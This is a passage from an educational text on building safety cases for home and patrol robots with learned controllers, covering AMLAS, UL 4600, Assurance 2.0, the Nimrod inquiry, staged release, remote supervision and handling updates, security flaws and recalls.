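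The three sub-claims add up to the limit, but they prove the top claim only if nothing else causes serious injuries. Someone could trip over the robot, or its battery could catch fire. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends writing down such a condition as a separate claim with its own evidence. Here that evidence would be a hazard analysis that covers tripping and fire.

The branches also rest on different kinds of evidence. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results. The contact branch combines a calculation with measurements that anyone can repeat. The falls branch needs statistics, and by the zero-failure bound, supporting its sub-claim through operation alone would take six million hours without such an injury.

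### Looking for doubts that defeat a claim

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak or doesn't bear on the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false.

A reviewer of the contact branch might ask what happens if the person has their back to a wall. By the contact formula, the 3 cm of padding allows this robot to move at about 0.8 m/s against an adult chest that is free to move. If the chest is trapped and the stricter 140 N limit applies, the robot may move at only about 0.3 m/s. The maker could change the gears to keep the robot to this lower speed. It would then take about half a minute to walk 10 m, which is tolerable for bringing someone a cup of tea. But slower legs make it harder for the robot to take a quick step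 after a shove, so the new gears weaken the falls branch, and the maker has to repeat those tests.

The scald branch has a more serious problem. The latch works whatever the learned policy does, but only if the drink is in the special cup, and a robot that can pick up toys can also pick up an ordinary mug of fresh tea. The maker therefore has to split the branch in two. One part covers spills from the latching cup, which have an independent barrier. The other covers hot drinks in ordinary mugs, where safety depends on the robot recognising the mug.

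### The share of critical hazards with an independent barrier

Yang and colleagues propose a simple measure of how far a safety case relies on the learned policy:

coverage = critical hazards with a barrier independent of the policy / all critical hazards

Critical hazards are those rated intolerable in the risk assessment. The fragment now has four: contact, falls, spills from the latching cup, and hot drinks in ordinary mugs. Only contact and latching-cup spills have independent barriers, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Before the reviewer noticed the mug, the maker would have reported 2/3, or 67%. Replacing the legs with a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power could raise coverage to 75%.

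The maker could also raise the figure to 60% without changing the robot, by listing blows from the arms and blows from the body as separate hazards. The measure also doesn't account for how often each hazard arises. Yang and colleagues warn that it is neither an estimate of remaining risk nor a pass mark, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors and timing. Their definition also seems to include a separate safety filter that uses a second neural network to find people. Tsai and colleagues point out that safeguards can each work correctly and still fail together if they all rely on the same outdated picture of the room.

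### Building the case for a learned component

To control the mug hazard, a network must recognise an ordinary mug before the hand closes on it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building the safety case for such a component. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

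In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the component has to achieve, given the rest of the robot. For example, if the hand also has a heat sensor that makes it reject hot objects, the network's requirements can be less demanding.

They then turn this into a testable requirement for the network. Suppose the maker allows 0.2 serious scalds per million hours from drinks in ordinary mugs. If the robot encounters a hot drink in an ordinary mug once every 100 hours, and one in 100 deliveries of such a drink would scald someone seriously, the network may miss at most one mug in 500. If it missed none of 1,500 independently chosen mugs, testers could be 95% confident that it meets this requirement.

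At the data stage, the images must be relevant (taken with the robot's own camera), complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign recogniser that has to handle 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that some gaps will remain, but the team has to identify them and explain why they don't make the system unsafe.

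During training, developers log their decisions and check candidate networks on images kept out of training. A separate team then tests the chosen network on data selected to make it fail. The developers never see this data, because they could otherwise fix those particular cases and leave the general weakness in place. Finally, engineers install the network in the robot and test the two together, since even an accurate recogniser doesn't help if it responds after the robot's hand has closed.

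AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole robot as given, so if the maker's hazard list is wrong, even a perfect AMLAS argument will support the wrong claim. It also involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component.

AMLAS was also designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. Developers often train balancing software by reinforcement learning instead, in which the software tries movements in a simulator and receives a score. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to this method. Since there is no fixed set of images to check, the data stage produces plans for training, testing and verification, and the team has to show that the simulator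 behaves like the real world. In the paper's example, a small delivery vehicle is required to ensure that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means a collision risk of at most 10%, but read literally it permits far more collisions. An assessor should catch such wording before anyone tests against it.

### What UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0 add

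UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous machine. UL wrote it mainly for self-driving vehicles, so a robot maker would have to adapt it. It lists many hazards and common omissions that the maker must either address or give a reason for not addressing, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no limit on injuries.

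It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show after release whether the claims still hold. In the fragment, the network should miss a hot ordinary mug at most about once per 50,000 hours. If 10,000 robots work three hours a day and a heat sensor in the hand logs every miss, the maker should see no more than about four misses a week. Thirty in a week would show that the claim was wrong. At the rate the maker has allowed, a serious scald would happen only about once every five and a half months on average.

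Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter way of reasoning within a safety case. They want evidence to be likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. One measure they discuss is

weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) is the probability if it is false. Suppose the network scores well on tidy photographs from the maker's own kitchen. A good network would do so 95% of the time and a bad one 90%, which gives a weight of 0.03. A run of 1,500 mugs in unfamiliar homes without a miss is much better evidence. A network ten times better than required would manage it about 74% of the time, and one that only just failed the requirement about 5%, so the weight is 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer judgements such as "low" or "high" to invented probabilities, but even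 a rough comparison shows that the kitchen photographs are nearly worthless.

### The Nimrod safety case

The most common criticism of safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion that the machine is safe and collect support for it. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The people working on it widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

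Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the original manufacturers wrote the Nimrod's safety case without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or poorly controlled when officials accepted it, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He calls many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and recommended renaming them "risk cases". A robot maker that infers safety from the absence of known serious injuries would repeat the Nimrod team's assumption with far less than 30 years of experience.

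Haddon-Cave wanted the organisation responsible for the aircraft to write the safety case itself, with help from the people who operate and maintain it. For a home robot, those people would include repair technicians, remote operators and some parents. Independent reviewers can still challenge the case, but they need access to the robot and its logs, freedom to choose their own tests, and a fee that doesn't depend on their verdict. Haddon-Cave also found that audits tended to check whether a team had followed the process rather than whether its argument was sound.

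Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the machine is unsafe. The maker could reward a second team for every doubt that forces a change. It can also test its reviewers by planting errors. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, they are probably finding about three-quarters of the errors, so about ten real ones may remain. This estimate is too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

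There is no generally accepted way to combine the remaining doubts about a safety case into one confidence figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that such a figure can be reliable, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. A regulator would learn more from a list of the remaining doubts, with the name of the person who accepted each one, than from a figure such as "97% confident".

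### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The evidence for safety cases is weaker than their wide use suggests. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Nimrod inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is an informed judgement about one accident. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

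Comparisons over time are hard to interpret. Britain made offshore oil and gas operators submit safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also changed the regulator and other safety rules. A later fall in accidents could have come from any of these changes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or instructions and no data on whether safety cases worked.

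Introducing the requirement for some groups of products earlier than others, and comparing the injuries each group causes, would give better evidence. In the meantime, an assessor can ask what the maker changed because of the safety case. In the fragment, the search for doubts led to slower gears and a separate test for mugs. If a long safety case has changed nothing about the robot, it was probably written to justify a decision already made.

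### Releasing the robot in stages

The maker can limit how many people its mistakes could hurt by releasing the robot in stages. The table gives an illustrative plan. At every stage, a patrol robot should have only the powers that the police force has already justified.

| Home robot | Patrol robot | Entry test | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, with dummies | Closed yard, with dummies | Outside reviewers accept the hazard list; every barrier passes its bench test | A barrier fails to act |
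| Homes of trained adult volunteers, with a tester in the room | Police training ground, with briefed officers as the crowd | 300 staged encounters in a row without a dangerous contact or fall | Any injury, or a fall within reach of a person |
| Supervised customers' homes, families with toddlers last | Quiet street, with an officer beside the robot | 10,000 hours at the previous stage without an injury needing medical care | Any serious injury, or more near misses than the safety case predicts |
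| General sale, in growing batches | Busy pavements, a few robots at a time | 300,000 hours at the previous stage without a serious injury; named people have accepted the remaining doubts | Any serious injury until the maker has found the cause, or a flaw that lets others command the robot |

Five hundred supervised homes, each using the robot for three hours a day, would take 200 days to reach 300,000 hours. This would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below ten serious injuries per million hours, which is ten times the limit in the top claim. At that rate, 10,000 robots would seriously injure someone about every three days, and a first batch of 1,000 about once a month. The maker should therefore start small and rely heavily on the independent barriers until it has logged more hours. Fifteen patrol robots working 11 hours a day would take five years to complete the same test,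 so police forces would have to pool their records or keep an officer beside each robot for much longer.

A strict stop rule will sometimes stop a robot that meets the limit. Even a robot that exactly met it would have a 26% chance of causing a serious injury within 300,000 hours. Stopping should therefore lead to an investigation instead of automatically ending the programme, and the maker should not restart just because the injury might have been bad luck.

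Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues give an example of 500 runs with no harm but 12 interventions. Reporting only that there was no harm would hide the fact that between zero and 2.4% of those runs would have gone wrong without help. If the maker cautiously counts all 12 as failures, the 95% upper bound on the long-run failure rate is about 3.9%.

### What a remote supervisor can prevent

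Suppose the video and the stop command together take 0.2 seconds to travel between a robot and its remote supervisor, who needs one second to react. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers

1 m/s × (0.2 s + 1 s) = 1.2 m

before it even begins to brake. If a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes by 3.1 m in that time. The drinks robot, limited to 0.3 m/s, would travel only 36 cm, but a low walking speed doesn't slow everything else. A mug knocked off a worktop 80 cm high reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds.

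One second is also optimistic for someone who has watched uneventful video for two hours. Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in safety cases that rely on human oversight. If a supervisor looks after 20 robots and each needs two minutes of help an hour, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so a robot that asks for help will often have to wait.

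The safety case shouldn't count remote supervision as a protection against collisions, falls or spills. A supervisor is useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether an unfamiliar cup is safe to carry or whether a patrol robot should enter a crowded street. Gao and colleagues argue that designers must state who may change, reject or replace an action, and whether that person can physically do so in time. The maker must also decide what happens when the owner and supervisor give conflicting orders, and how the robot reaches a safe state by itself when the connection fails.

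### What reopens the case

A software update can invalidate some branches of the safety case and leave others intact. According to Yang and colleagues, a hazard controlled by the policy may need new evidence whenever the policy changes. A hazard with an independent barrier mainly needs new evidence when the barrier, its sensors, its timing or the operating conditions change. In the fragment, every new version of the policy reopens the branches on falls and ordinary mugs, but not those on contact or the latching cup. Because the maker chose legs, it has to repeat the falls tests 12 times a year if it updates the policy monthly.

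Yang and colleagues recommend four steps for an update:

1. Run the new software alongside the old without letting it move the robot.
2. Release it to a few robots or for limited uses.
3. Compare it with the old version in every situation the case covers.
4. Extend it to the fleet or restore the old version, using thresholds fixed in advance.

Both early steps can miss faults. In the first, the old software still controls the robot, so nobody sees what would have happened if the robot had made the new software's movements. In the second, 100 robots working three hours a day for a week provide 2,100 hours of operation. Even if they injure nobody, the serious injury rate could still be about 1,400 per million hours, so a small release can reveal only gross faults.

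An update can be dangerous without affecting the robot's success rate. Yang and colleagues describe an invented case in which new camera software leaves task success at 96%, but the slowest 1% of control cycles take at least 128 milliseconds, up from at least 72 and over the limit of 100. They would restrict the robot's motion, halt the release and restore the last tested combination of software and settings. A robot may also change without its maker's knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI system that depends on another company's language model can change when that company updates the model. A robot maker should therefore fix the model version by contract or make sure that no safety claim depends on it.

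Learning in the home is harder to control than updates. If each robot adjusts its own policy, 10,000 robots may soon be running 10,000 different versions, and hours of safe operation by one robot are weak evidence that another is safe. The maker could let robots learn where the cups are kept while keeping the parameters that control movement fixed. It could also collect what the robots have learned and test it as a single update.

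New hardware, such as a stronger hand, requires new tests, but existing hardware also changes as it ages. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a new robot needs 1.90 m of separation from a walking person. Later, its reaction time is 60 milliseconds longer, its braking is weaker (1.2 m/s² instead of 2.0) and its position measurements are 10 cm less certain, so it needs 2.86 m. A gap of 2.0 m would still pass the original check, even though the robot could no longer stop in time.

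The home can also change while the robot stays the same, as when a baby learns to walk or a grandparent moves in after a hip operation. Yang and colleagues use invented figures to show how a change in use can lower a fleet's success rate from 96.2% to 94.25%, even though the robots perform each task as well as before. The maker should regularly ask owners who lives with the robot, and restrict what it does when the household no longer matches the operating conditions.

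### When someone else can command the robot

A security flaw can invalidate an assumption that many branches of a safety case rely on. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot, and the infected robot could then infect others nearby.

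Failure rates for brakes and sensors describe random faults, so they don't help estimate the risk from an attacker, who can choose the moment and may reach thousands of robots on the same evening. Gears, padding and a mechanical latch would still work on a hijacked drinks robot, so the attacker couldn't make it walk into someone fast, but could make it fall on a child or fetch a boiling mug. A scanner would protect people only if nobody could change its settings over the network.

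The maker should therefore keep the settings of safety devices off the network and have the robot reject updates that lack the maker's digital signature. It should also let owners disconnect the robot from the network without losing its protections. If a security flaw appears, the maker must reassess every branch of the safety case that assumed the robot would obey only authorised commands, even if nobody has yet exploited the flaw.

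### Recording, reporting and recall

An investigator needs to know what the robot detected and did. Yang and colleagues list the minimum for an event recorder: the time, the sensor data, the robot's estimate of the situation, the action the policy proposed, the action after the safety filter, the operating mode, and the exact versions of software and hardware. The investigator needs both the proposed and the filtered action to tell whether the policy chose badly or the filter turned a good choice into a bad one. The recorder could continually overwrite its data and keep only the minute around a fall, collision or emergency stop, which would limit how much of family life it stores.

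Yang and colleagues also propose checking these records before release. If a maker samples 20 safety-critical events with seven entries each and finds 133 of the 140 entries intact, the records are 95% complete. They would require 100%, and also a rehearsal in which staff reconstruct an incident within a set time. They also want exactly one person to have final authority over each type of incident, so that a report of a scald doesn't get passed back and forth between the software team and the supplier of the robot's hand.

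The maker should report serious injuries and dangerous near misses to someone outside the company, even if the law doesn't require it. A regulator that receives the recorder's data directly doesn't have to rely on the company's summary, which may leave out important facts. For example, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal regulator. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of checked safety cases that oversight bodies could search. If a latch failed on one maker's cup, these bodies could find other robots that depend on the same part.

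Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software that had made a car pull over. A robot maker could send such a correction overnight, but if 5% of 10,000 robots were offline, 500 would still have the fault. One solution is to require a new authorisation every week before a robot may carry hot drinks. The authorisation should expire only between tasks, so that the robot never stops with a full cup in its hand. A cracked gear or worn latch needs a physical repair, and the maker can switch off the affected task until then.

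Before lifting the restriction, the maker should recreate the incident with a dummy and cool water. It should test the old version first, to confirm that the test reproduces the failure, and then the new one. It should also add the incident to its permanent set of tests and repeat the tests for every branch the repair could affect. For example, a robot retrained to keep its arms away from children may now lean back too far while holding a full cup and lose its balance.
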